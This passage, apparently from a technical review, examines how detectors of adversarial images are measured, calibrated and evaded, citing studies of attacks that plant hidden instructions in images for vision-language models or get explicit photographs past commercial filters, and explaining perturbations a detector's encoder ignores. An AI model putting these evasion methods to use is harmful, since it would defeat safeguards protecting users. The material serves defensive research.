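Researchers often report a detector's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic), the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but false-alarm rates below 1 percent make up only a hundredth of the curve's width.

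A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at low false-alarm rates. Suppose that 2 percent of clean images, perhaps pictures of gravel and foliage, score higher than every adversarial image, and that all other clean images score lower than every adversarial image. The AUROC is 98 percent, but to get a false-alarm rate below 2 percent, the operator has to set the threshold above the score of every adversarial image, so the detection rate is zero. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which concerns attacks on a surgical robot, warns of the same effect.

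A real detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many adversarial images at a low false-alarm rate. Yun and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 against the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It flagged 95.4 percent of the adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, 86.8 percent at 5 percent, and 57.7 percent at 1 percent. These and the other points they report imply an AUROC of about 97 percent.

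*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest tolerable false-alarm rate. For someone choosing a detector, the most useful figure is the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

### The base rate

Most images that a detector meets are clean, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Take a million images of which 100 are adversarial, and a detector that catches 95 percent of them:

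| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

In general, if a share π of the images is adversarial, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When attacks are rare, lowering f helps far more than raising d. A perfect detection rate would add only five true alarms to each row of the table.

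*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In Axelsson's example, a network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software catches all 20, it needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most such detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100.

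The same thing happens with detectors of hijacked AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 87.9 percent. When attacks made up 2 percent of its inputs, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true alarm. At 0.1 percent, the ratio would be about 250 to 1.

The best threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of images that are adversarial. Yun and colleagues count a clean image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector doesn't flag it, and an adversarial image if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, their system handles 91.8 percent of images correctly at a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 84.6 percent at a 10 percent rate. If half the images are adversarial, the 10 percent rate is better, with 90.9 percent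 handled correctly compared with 81.6 percent at the 1 percent rate. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

### How many clean images a test needs

If a detector raises no false alarm on n clean images, one can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 clean images if there are no false alarms, and about 47,000 if there is one.

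These images must not have been used to set the threshold, and calibration needs about the same number of additional images. The rule of Tong, Feng and Li works only with at least log δ / log(1 − α) calibration images, which is 29,956 for a target α of 0.01 percent and a δ of 5 percent. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one unusual image can raise it and cause the detector to miss attacks. A larger set makes the threshold less dependent on single images.

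Both calculations assume that the images are independent. Thirty thousand frames from ten videos contain far less information than 30,000 unrelated photographs.

### What shifts clean scores

A threshold is valid only for images like those in the calibration set. A clean image's score depends on which details the autoencoder loses and how much losing them changes the embedding, and several ordinary differences between images affect both. The table lists the expected effects, but their size and even their direction can vary between autoencoders.

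| Difference | Expected effect on clean scores | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | JPEG removes fine detail but adds faint block edges, so scores may go up or down | Save the same images at several quality settings |
| Resizing | Shrinking packs detail into fewer pixels and tends to raise scores; enlarging tends to lower them | Resize the same images by several factors, with every method in use |
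| Fine texture | Autoencoders blur gravel, foliage and fabric, which raises scores | Score a separate set of textured images |
| Text | Small letters come back distorted, and encoders such as CLIP respond to words | Score screenshots, documents and signs, grouped by letter size |
| Unusual subjects | X-rays or satellite images may reconstruct badly, though some unfamiliar images reconstruct well | Score each kind separately |

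The operator keeps the threshold fixed and measures the false-alarm rate separately for each group of images. The 3/n rule also applies per group, so 300 screenshots without a false alarm support only the claim that the false-alarm rate for screenshots is below 1 percent.

Yun and colleagues altered clean images and tested them against a threshold meant to give a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The rate stayed between 4.7 and 6.5 percent after a slight blur or a change in brightness or contrast, but rose to 35 percent with strong random noise and to 78.8 percent with pixelation. Recalibrating the threshold on images with the same alteration brought every rate back to between 4.5 and 5.4 percent.

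However, recalibrating a detector doesn't necessarily make it useful again. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) calibrated several detectors on ordinary photographs for a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, then tested them on satellite images. One was GeoLID, which examines how an embedding's distances to its clean neighbours are distributed. *VoteAlign* adapted it from a detector in *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). GeoLID flagged 57 percent of the clean satellite images. Recalibrating it on satellite images reduced this to 0.2 percent, but its detection rate fell from 84 to 29 percent.

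An operator should recalibrate the threshold after any change to the autoencoder, the encoder or the way the system resizes and stores images, and before accepting images from a new source. Because attacks are rare, the share of flagged images is normally close to the false-alarm rate, so a change in that share may also mean the threshold needs recalibrating. A wave of attacks would raise the share too, so someone should inspect a sample of the flagged images first. The new calibration images need to come from a trusted source, since an attacker who can add high-scoring images to the set can raise the threshold.

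Separate thresholds for photographs and screenshots would keep the false-alarm rate even across both. But attackers can choose which kind of image to send, and they will prefer the kind in which attacks are harder to detect.

### Which attacks to count

The detection rate should include only attacks that fool the receiver. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 images, of which 400 fool the receiver. The detector flags 200 of those 400 and 590 of the other 600. Its detection rate over all 1,000 images is 79 percent, but it misses half of the images that fool the receiver. Including failed attacks can also make the rate too low, if the detector misses a larger share of them than of the successful ones.

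Most of the images in Vacanti and Van Looveren's full-access test were failed attacks of this kind, so the test's AUROC is weak evidence of how well the detector catches harmful ones.

Testers need to define a successful attack before they look at the detector's scores. With a classifier, they can count images that it labels correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. With a vision-language model, they can fix a set of questions in advance and count images for which the attack changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They should run this test on the model that will receive the images, because an attack made on another model may not work on it.

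Another useful figure is the share of all attempts that both fool the receiver and pass the detector, which Yun and colleagues call the joint success rate. In the example it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. This rate reflects attacks that fail even without the detector, while the detection rate measures what the detector contributes.

### VoteAlign, a detector designed for few false alarms

VoteAlign, which Wan and Yang presented in November 2026, protects a CLIP image classifier. It uses three small networks to compute scores from CLIP's internal activations at three depths, without reconstructing the image. Wan and Yang trained these networks on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. They trained two of the networks specifically to rank attacks above the top-scoring 1 percent of clean images, because the highest-scoring clean images determine the threshold.

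VoteAlign rescales the three scores, averages them and compares the average with a threshold. Wan and Yang set this threshold with the rule of Tong, Feng and Li, using 50,000 clean photographs and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. VoteAlign then raises an alarm only if a separate linear classifier, trained on the same activations, agrees. This second test can only remove alarms, so the limit on the false-alarm rate still holds. Across ten retrained versions, it removed 62 percent of the false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8. A reconstruction-based detector could use the same arrangement, with the second-encoder score as the first test.

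The main attack in the evaluation was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like those of Goodfellow and colleagues within a budget of 3/255. Of 5,000 attacked photographs, 3,066 fooled CLIP, and VoteAlign flagged all but one of these. It also flagged 27 of 100,000 clean photographs, so its false-alarm rate is below 0.037 percent with 95 percent confidence. TTP, the strongest competing method, detected 95.6 percent of the attacks with 89 false alarms after calibration on the same clean images.

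VoteAlign detected at least 99.48 percent of successful attacks in each of the five attack settings. TTP detected only 59 percent in the hardest setting, a PGD variant with a different measure of error. GeoLID detected between 13 and 27 percent across the five. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistently high AUROC for the original GeoLID detector, but the results are not directly comparable because Wan and Yang adapted it to their CLIP model and trained it on only 256 pairs.

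Even VoteAlign's false-alarm rate of 0.027 percent would be a burden where attacks are rare. In the example of a million images with 100 attacks, it would produce about 270 false alarms, so only about 27 percent of alarms would be true. There is less evidence about its rate on other kinds of images. VoteAlign raised no alarms on 2,000 clean satellite images, which supports only a rate below 0.15 percent, and it flagged 5 of 2,000 close-ups of textures.

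The detection rates were also measured under favourable conditions. VoteAlign's training attacks had the same budget as the test attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Wan and Yang acknowledge that earlier reports had used the same test images, so some design choices may suit those images in particular.

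## Detection rates against attackers who ignore the detector

Detectors that compare an image with a reconstruction or other copy vary widely against unaware attackers, from almost perfect separation of adversarial and clean images to almost no separation. The studies described here compute related scores rather than the same-encoder score, so their evidence for it is indirect.

### Reconstruction error in pixels and in hidden layers

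Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used the pixel gap to detect attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier. They trained a decoder to redraw each digit from a bottleneck of ten numbers and the classifier's logits, the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities. If an attack makes the classifier read a 4 as a 9, the logits steer the decoder towards a 9, and the reconstruction no longer matches the image. The attack changed each image in small steps, with a penalty on the size of the change instead of a fixed limit. The average difference between image and reconstruction detected these attacks with an AUROC of 96.2 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the logits as crucial, so this result is weak evidence about the pixel gap of an ordinary autoencoder.

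Hendrycks and Gimpel's main detector is similar to an autoencoder in that it measures how strongly an image extends along the directions that a PCA autoencoder discards, which are the principal components that vary least in the training images. It then divides each measurement by its usual spread, so a small change in a direction where natural images hardly vary has a large effect on the score. Against an attack that took a single step of 10/255, the detector had an AUROC of 100 percent on all three datasets tested. Against an attack that took repeated steps of 1/255, its AUROC was 92.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 92.4 percent on Tiny-ImageNet.

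The detection rate stayed at 100 percent on handwritten digits, but digits are an unusually easy case. Every digit altered by a single-step attack lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. This is probably because digit images, unlike photographs, have pixels near the border that are black in almost every clean image, so any change to them stands out.

Later detectors reconstructed the classifier's activations instead of its input pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained a separate autoencoder on each of several layers of a classifier, using only clean images. For a layer with activations h, they computed the reconstruction error ‖h − D(E(h))‖² and the length of the code E(h). They used ResNet and DenseNet classifiers that labelled small photographs and house numbers.

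Larger perturbations increased the reconstruction error much more than they changed the length of the code. This supports the conjecture that adversarial images leave the region of natural ones, at least inside the classifier. But the layer at which they left it depended on the attack. Images from the single-step attack stood out after the first block of layers. Those from PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes, kept normal-looking activations through several layers and stood out mainly in the last ones. The pixel gap is measured only at the input, where these subtler attacks are hardest to detect. Embeddings come from the end of an encoder, so this result is a reason to compare embeddings.

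Yun and colleagues also look for a mismatch inside the receiver, but they use the output of its last hidden layer, z_L, as the code. Small networks Rₖ learn from clean images to rebuild the activations zₖ of each earlier layer, with an error of

eₖ = ‖zₖ − Rₖ(z_L)‖².

The score is high when the average error is large and when a few layers account for most of it. Yun and colleagues expected attacks to affect layers unevenly and tested this on 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. They compared each clean image with an altered version and measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. This growth exceeded the normal range at some layer in 3.6 percent of cases for harmless alterations such as cropping and flipping, and in 87.5 percent of cases for attacks. For attacks, the largest jump made up 70 percent of the total growth in the difference on average.

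A second score measures how much slightly transforming the image changes the classifier's output, relative to how much it changes the classifier's hidden layers. The table gives the AUROC of both scores in percent. The receiver was a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, layer error | CIFAR-10, output change | ImageNet, layer error | ImageNet, output change |
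|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) | 99.93 | 97.50 | 94.31 | 96.18 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 (about 5/255) | 96.89 | 98.61 | 99.99 | 97.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.99 | 97.08 | 92.18 | 94.06 |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 99.99 | 99.60 | – | – |
| Square Attack, a random search | 85.38 | 97.47 | – | – |

On ImageNet, the layer error detected PGD almost perfectly but did worse on the cruder single-step attack, even though that attack had a larger budget. It did worst on the Square Attack, which doesn't use the classifier's gradients. A detector tested only on gradient-based attacks may therefore have a weakness that those tests don't reveal.

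Combining the two scores gave an AUROC of 99.85 percent for the single-step attack on CIFAR-10, but the same paper reports a detection rate of only 57.7 percent for this attack at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The two tests must have differed in some way, because a detection rate no higher than 57.7 percent at false-alarm rates up to 1 percent limits the AUROC to 99.58 percent. The 57.7 percent figure is the safer guide for anyone planning to use the detector at a low false-alarm rate.

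Yun and colleagues also tested a gradient-free attack called SimBA, which sends the classifier up to 1,000 slightly different versions of an image and uses the outputs to choose each next change. With a budget of 8/255, it fooled the unprotected ResNet-110 on 94.5 percent of images. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, only 2.4 percent of images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the detection rate was about 97.5 percent. At a 50 percent false-alarm rate, 2.2 percent still fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Those images scored lower than the median clean image, so no usable threshold would have detected them.

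### Shifts in the autoencoder's own code

The closest relative of the same-encoder score is the *latent shift* in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*. The attacker alters the activations as they pass between the two machines that share the classifier, so no pixel changes and there is no perturbation budget. The detector's autoencoder compresses the activations to a code z of 128 numbers. A small network T, trained together with the autoencoder, maps this code to another one, and the latent shift is

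‖z − T(z)‖.

The same-encoder score would have E(D(z)) in place of T(z).

On a clean connection, a detector that combined the latent shift with the reconstruction error of the activations caught 94.5 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent. This test used a VGG19 classifier and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When bursts of interference also disturbed the activations, the detector caught 95.8 percent of attacks, but the false-alarm rate rose to 30.1 percent. Interference harms the classifier much less, so the detector can flag changes that the receiver tolerates. Even a level of interference that *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection* classes as severe lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points.

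The remedy was to add two statistics, the median of the reconstruction errors across all the activations and the typical distance of the errors from that median. Interference changes only a few activations, though by a lot, so it barely affects either statistic. For one strong attack on VGG19's layer 20, adding them raised the AUROC from 44.3 to 81.5 percent under moderate interference. Under extreme interference, the AUROC was 46.5 percent even with them, no better than guessing. An image detector could similarly take the median of the patch distances instead of their average, but it would then miss a perturbation confined to a few patches.

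Detection also depended on which layer's activations the attacker altered. Under severe interference, the AUROC was above 99 percent for layers 12, 16 and 18, but 55.5 percent for layer 20. Altered activations from deeper layers resembled normal ones more closely and made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers, so the most damaging attacks were among the hardest to detect.

These figures probably overstate how well the detector works, because the attack was crude. The attacker passes the activations through their own autoencoder, moves the code part of the way towards a randomly drawn one, and decodes the result. Encoding and decoding alone, without moving the code, changed AlexNet's answer in 83 percent of cases at layer 3 and MobileNet's in 97 percent at layer 20. The detector may therefore have recognised badly rebuilt activations more than the deliberate change to the code.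 Changing an image's pixel values by a few steps out of 255 does not introduce these reconstruction errors.

Evidence about VAEs and real image perturbations comes from adversarial images made for a different purpose, to stop image generators from learning a face or an artist's style from published pictures. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, examined nine methods of making such images, eight with a budget of 16/255 and one at its maximum strength. They encoded photographs of faces with the VAE of a latent diffusion model and measured how far each alteration moved the code. All nine moved it further than random noise clipped to 16/255 did, and the altered photographs reconstructed worse than the originals.

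That agrees with the weighted-sum argument. But the distance Peng and colleagues measured, ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, requires the clean photograph x, which a detector doesn't have. It shows that the perturbation changes the code, but not that decoding and re-encoding moves the new code unusually far. The dog that takes on the code of a fire engine, for example, would keep nearly the same code after decoding and re-encoding, so the detector would miss it. The averages also come from only four images per method.

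### Shifts in a second encoder's embedding

In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what is effectively a second-encoder score on the same kind of altered photograph. They passed clean and altered pictures of faces, cats and sheep through the VAE of a latent diffusion model and compared each picture with its reconstruction. They used four methods of alteration with a budget of 16/255. One measure was the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and its reconstruction, which makes CLIP the second encoder F.

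The average cosine similarity between a picture and its reconstruction was 0.9761 for clean faces and 0.8742 for faces altered with the AdvDM method. The cosine distance therefore rose about fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.126. LPIPS, the perceptual distance that AEROBLADE uses, rose from 0.0324 to 0.1189, and the pixel difference also rose. All four methods had the same effect on all three kinds of picture.

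Xu and colleagues give a fivefold difference in average distance but don't report how much individual pictures vary, so nobody can derive a detection rate from the averages. If one clean face in fifty has a distance above 0.126, for example, a detector with a low false-alarm rate would miss most of the altered faces.

Detection also depends on the attacker's perturbation budget. Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the shift in the embedding. If that shift is proportional to the perturbation, halving the budget to 8/255 would cut the added distance from 0.102 to about 0.025, and the altered faces would average about twice the clean score instead of five times. This estimate is rough because neither the VAE nor CLIP is linear.

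AdvDM also attacks the image generator, not CLIP. CLIP probably gives the altered photograph nearly the same embedding as the unaltered one, and the score rises because the VAE returns a distorted picture. In an attack on the receiver, the encoder gives the altered image a misleading embedding, and the score rises only if the VAE removes the perturbation. Xu and colleagues' measurements don't show whether the VAE would remove it.

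*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did attack the receiver, in this case three vision-language models (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP). Its perturbations work like hidden instructions. The model still describes the picture correctly, but its answers take on a positive tone, switch to Spanish or include an advertisement. The attack used PGD with a budget of 32/255, four times the common one, on 15 photographs with 12 instructions.

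To detect the attack, Zhang and colleagues made six altered copies of each image, for instance by compressing, blurring or flipping it. They embedded the original and the copies with the receiver's encoder, then compared each copy's embedding with the original's. This is the second-encoder score with the receiver's encoder as F and an image edit in place of the autoencoder. JPEG compression and blurring are the most relevant edits because, like a VAE, they discard fine detail.

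The table shows the average cosine similarity for clean and attacked images. The percentages in brackets are rough AUROCs, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed.

| Copy | MiniGPT-4, clean / attacked | LLaVA, clean / attacked | InstructBLIP, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.880 / 0.555 (99%) | 0.417 / 0.390 (55%) | 0.494 / 0.285 (over 99%) |
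| Blur | 0.621 / 0.549 (67%) | 0.525 / 0.374 (78%) | 0.586 / 0.277 (over 99%) |
| Horizontal flip | 0.990 / 0.706 (99%) | 0.322 / 0.275 (68%) | 0.332 / 0.209 (98%) |
| Average of all six | 0.860 / 0.605 | 0.452 / 0.396 | 0.496 / 0.310 |

The comparison thus nearly separates the two groups on one model but hardly works on LLaVA, where even clean images had an average similarity of only 0.452 to their copies. Harmless edits therefore move LLaVA's embedding almost as much as removing an attack does. When the edit changed the colours, attacked images were more similar to their copies (0.407) than clean images were (0.337). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method may not work for LLaVA.

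JPEG compression removed much of the attack's effect on MiniGPT-4. The share of answers about attacked images that had the positive tone the attacker wanted fell from 44 percent to 23 percent, close to the 18 percent for clean images. The embedding of the compressed copy had therefore lost most of what the attacker added, as this kind of comparison requires.

Even the good results call for caution. The average similarity for clean images on MiniGPT-4 is given as 0.860, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.685 for what appears to be the same measurement. The lower figure would shrink the gap between clean and attacked images from 0.255 to 0.08. The test also included attacks that hardly worked. On LLaVA, for instance, the instruction to be negative raised the share of negative answers only from 3 to 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues set no threshold and report no detection rate.

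BEYOND, a 2024 detector that Yun and colleagues used for comparison, provides better evidence for using a separate encoder. It checks whether an image and its altered copies are consistent, using an encoder that learned from unlabelled images and is separate from the receiver. Its AUROC was between 98.9 and 99.3 percent for all five attacks on CIFAR-10, including the Square Attack, and between 95.5 and 97.6 percent for three attacks on ImageNet. Its performance varied less across attacks than that of the layer error, but it had almost 12 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 it protected.

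A vision-language model allows a more drastic kind of copy. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes a method called MirrorCheck, which has the receiver write a caption for the image, generates a new picture from the caption with Stable Diffusion, and compares the embeddings of the two pictures. If the receiver mistakes a dog for a fire engine, the new picture shows a fire engine. No part of the perturbation can survive, because the new picture is made only from the caption. But the new picture also loses everything the caption leaves out, so clean images should score higher than with an ordinary autoencoder.

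### When reconstruction error stays normal

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* also reports that reconstruction error, tried as a detection score, showed "negligible differences" between clean and attacked images. A *sparse autoencoder* has a code much longer than its input, but only a few of the numbers in the code can be nonzero. The researchers trained several on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. Each code had 32,768 numbers, of which at most 64 could be nonzero. The test images were ordinary photographs and medical images, with adversarial versions made by three recent attacks. The researchers give no figures for reconstruction error and left it out of their comparison.

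This seems to contradict the results of Wójcik and colleagues, who also reconstructed activations and found the error useful. But their autoencoder had a narrow bottleneck, which can reproduce only what is typical of the training images. A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features can combine them to represent unusual activations, so it may reconstruct attacked images just as well as clean ones.

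The attacks differ as well. Two of the three, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, push the image towards the embedding of a chosen target picture. If they succeed, the activations resemble those of another natural image, and an autoencoder trained on natural images reconstructs them well. The attacks that Wójcik and colleagues used only had to change a label, and could produce activations unlike those of any natural image. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody has tested them separately.

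The set of active features did contain evidence of the attack. The researchers used 100 attacked images to find the 256 features that attacks activate most, then counted how many of these were active in each new image. With a threshold meant to give a 2 percent false-alarm rate, a version that combined three layers detected 97.0 percent of attacks on average. It detected 96.2 percent when the attacked images used to choose the features came from a different dataset. A similar count might work on an image autoencoder's code, but it requires examples of attacks, which the scores based on reconstruction do not.

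The choice of layer mattered here too, but this time the earlier layer worked better. Features derived from images made with SSA-CWA, an older attack, caught 35 of 100 images made with M-Attack when taken from the layer that feeds the language model, and 91 when taken from the first block of the vision encoder. The researchers suggest that the two attacks produce similar fine textures, which early layers respond to, but affect the overall content of the embedding differently. A detector that uses only the final embedding would miss the textures.

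### What makes the signal strong or weak

Comparing embeddings works best when the copy barely changes the embedding of a clean image. On MiniGPT-4, clean images and their flipped copies had a similarity of 0.990 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so even a modest shift on an attacked image would stand out. On LLaVA, the corresponding figures were 0.322 and 0.099. Anyone building a detector can measure this before running any attacks. If the chosen encoder gives clean images and their reconstructions very different embeddings, a better threshold will not help much.

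For a given attack, the signal should also weaken as the perturbation shrinks. Detection is still possible at a small budget, since BEYOND had an AUROC of 99.3 percent against PGD at about 5/255 on CIFAR-10, but BEYOND compares an image with altered copies, not with a reconstruction. Xu and colleagues used a VAE's reconstructions but tested only 16/255 and did not attack the receiver. These studies did not measure how well a VAE and a separate encoder would detect an attack on the receiver at 8/255.

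Detection rates also depend on the attacker's aim. Untargeted attacks are probably easier to detect than targeted ones, so a test that uses only untargeted attacks is likely to overstate how well a detector works against an attacker who wants the image misread in a particular way.

The missing experiment for the same-encoder score is small. Peng and colleagues already had the altered photographs, their codes and their reconstructions. Encoding each reconstruction again, and doing the same for the clean photographs, would give the score for both groups.

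## Why a detector using one encoder can miss an attack on another

An adversarial perturbation works because it changes the image in a direction that the receiver's encoder is very sensitive to. Another encoder may hardly respond to changes in that direction. If the detector uses that other encoder, the receiver can misread the image while the detector's score stays normal.

Let F be the receiver's encoder and G the detector's. If the detector computes the same-encoder score, G is the autoencoder's own encoder E. G can also be a separate encoder that differs from F, such as CLIP when the receiver uses SigLIP-2.

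### The first-order estimate

A small perturbation δ changes an embedding roughly linearly:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + J_F δ.

J_F is the *Jacobian* of F at x, a matrix that lists how fast each number in the embedding changes with each number in the image. The harm to the receiver is therefore about

‖J_F δ‖.

The detector measures the distance between G's embeddings of the image and its reconstruction. Let r again be the part of the clean image that the autoencoder loses, and δ′ the part of the perturbation that survives reconstruction. The score is then about

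‖J_G r + J_G(δ − δ′)‖.

If the autoencoder removes the whole perturbation, δ′ is zero and the second term is J_G δ. Because the attack's harm depends only on F and the detector's score depends only on G, a harmful attack raises the score only to the extent that the two encoders respond to the same perturbation directions.

The term J_G r is the ordinary reconstruction error as G registers it, and it gives clean images their scores. An attack can add at most ‖J_G(δ − δ′)‖ to the score. If the clean image scores s and the alarm threshold is t, the detector is certain to miss the attack when

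‖J_G(δ − δ′)‖ ≤ t − s.

The threshold has to lie above almost all clean scores, so it is well above the score of a typical clean image. If clean images score 0.10 on average and the threshold is 0.25, an attack on an average image must add more than 0.15 to the score to be detected. An attack that adds less goes undetected, however large an error it causes in the receiver, because some clean images score just as high.

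Single-number embeddings show how much G's response can vary. Let F(x) = w·x and G(x) = v·x, where all the weights have magnitude m. The attack changes each of the image's n numbers by ε in the direction that raises F, so F rises by εmn. If v and w have the same sign for a share p of the numbers, G changes by

εmn(2p − 1).

For a 224 × 224 colour image and a budget of 8/255, F rises by about 4,700m. G rises by about 2,400m if 75 percent of the signs agree and by 470m if 55 percent agree. If the signs are unrelated, G typically changes by only about 12m, as it would for random noise. An attack on one encoder can therefore noticeably affect another even if the two are only slightly similar.

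The factor 2p − 1 is the cosine of the angle between w and v. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that attacks transfer better when the angle between two models' gradients, the directions in which their errors grow fastest, is small. Transfer also depended strongly on how vulnerable the target model itself was, which corresponds here to the size of its Jacobian.

Even an encoder that responds to the attack only as it would to noise may give a higher score. Suppose the autoencoder's error is about 5/255 per colour value, it removes an unrelated perturbation of 8/255, and G is equally sensitive in all directions. The total difference between image and reconstruction is then about √(5² + 8²) = 9.4 steps out of 255, and the score nearly doubles. But a clean photograph of gravel with twice the usual reconstruction error would score about the same, so the detector could not distinguish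 them.

An encoder that compresses an image must ignore some directions of pixel change. The VAE in Qwen-Image-2.0 reduces 196,608 numbers to 16,384, so to first order at least 180,224 independent directions have no effect on its code. A perturbation made up only of these directions leaves the code, the reconstruction and the same-encoder score almost unchanged. This counting argument does not apply to SigLIP-2, whose patch embeddings contain more numbers than the image, but SigLIP-2 can still respond very weakly to some directions.

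### A mismatched encoder and the four outcomes

In the earlier example with the image (1, 2, 0), the receiver's reading is F = first number + 20 × third number. Raising the third number by 0.1 changes F from 1 to 3. The autoencoder resets the third number to 0, which returns F to 1, so a detector that uses F gives a score of 2.

If the detector uses G = first + second, G outputs 3 for both the attacked image (1, 2, 0.1) and its reconstruction (1, 2, 0), so the score is 0. The Jacobians are J_F = (1, 0, 20) and J_G = (1, 1, 0), so with δ = (0, 0, 0.1), J_F δ = 2 and J_G δ = 0. Changing the threshold would not help, because clean images also score 0.

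An attack can change the output of both encoders, only the receiver's, only the detector's, or neither. We can illustrate all four outcomes with the five-number image (1, 2, 0, 0, 0). The autoencoder still keeps only the first two numbers, F is still the first number plus 20 times the third, and G is now the sum of the first two numbers plus 20 times the fourth.

| Encoders that the attack moves | Numbers raised by 0.1 | Receiver's reading | Detector's score | What the detector reports |
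|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | third and fourth | 1 → 3 | 2 | an alarm, correctly |
| Only the receiver's | third | 1 → 3 | 0 | nothing, so it misses the attack |
| Only the detector's | fourth | stays 1 | 2 | an alarm, though the receiver reads the image correctly |
| Neither | fifth | stays 1 | 0 | nothing, correctly |

With real encoders, there is no sharp line between these outcomes. An attack that shifts both encoders' embeddings triggers the detector only if the autoencoder removes enough of the perturbation to push the score above the threshold.

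An alarm is harder to classify when the attack changes the image's embedding only in the detector's encoder. The alarm doesn't count towards the false-alarm rate, because the image isn't clean, or towards the detection rate, because the attack failed. Staff still have to deal with it, although some operators will want to know about failed attempts.

### Attacks that move many encoders

The clearest evidence that one perturbation can move many encoders comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the weights of the commercial models they attacked. They used several public CLIP encoders f₁, …, f_k instead, and searched for an image x within 8/255 of the original that solves

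maximise Σᵢ sim(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(t)),

where t is the target picture. The search was ordinary PGD with 15,000 steps. It also varied the image at random along the way, so that the attack would depend less on the details of the chosen encoders.

Searching for a perturbation with several encoders favours the directions they have in common. Suppose each encoder's gradient is the sum of a shared part c and a private part unrelated to the other encoders' private parts. Over k encoders, the shared parts add up to k·c, while the private parts partly cancel and grow only as √k. The perturbation is therefore more likely to affect an encoder not used in the search.

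| Attacker's aim | Altered images | Commercial models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model name a chosen other person | 90 | 4 | 22–54% |
| Stop the model naming the right person | 90 | 4 | 84–96% |
| Get an image generator to accept an explicit photograph | 100 | 3 | 70–100% |
| Make the model call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 6 | 38–100% |

The altered images also caused errors in other systems. Two commercial filters flagged the explicit originals with an average confidence above 98 percent, but rated the altered versions neutral with an average confidence above 90 percent. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered picture of Donald Trump.

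The first two rows of the table are somewhat encouraging for detection, because a detector can respond to a shift in the receiver's embedding in any direction, while the attacker needs a shift in a particular direction to cause the intended misreading. In those rows, the models failed to name the right person far more often than they named the attacker's choice, so many attacks that missed their target still disturbed the encoder.

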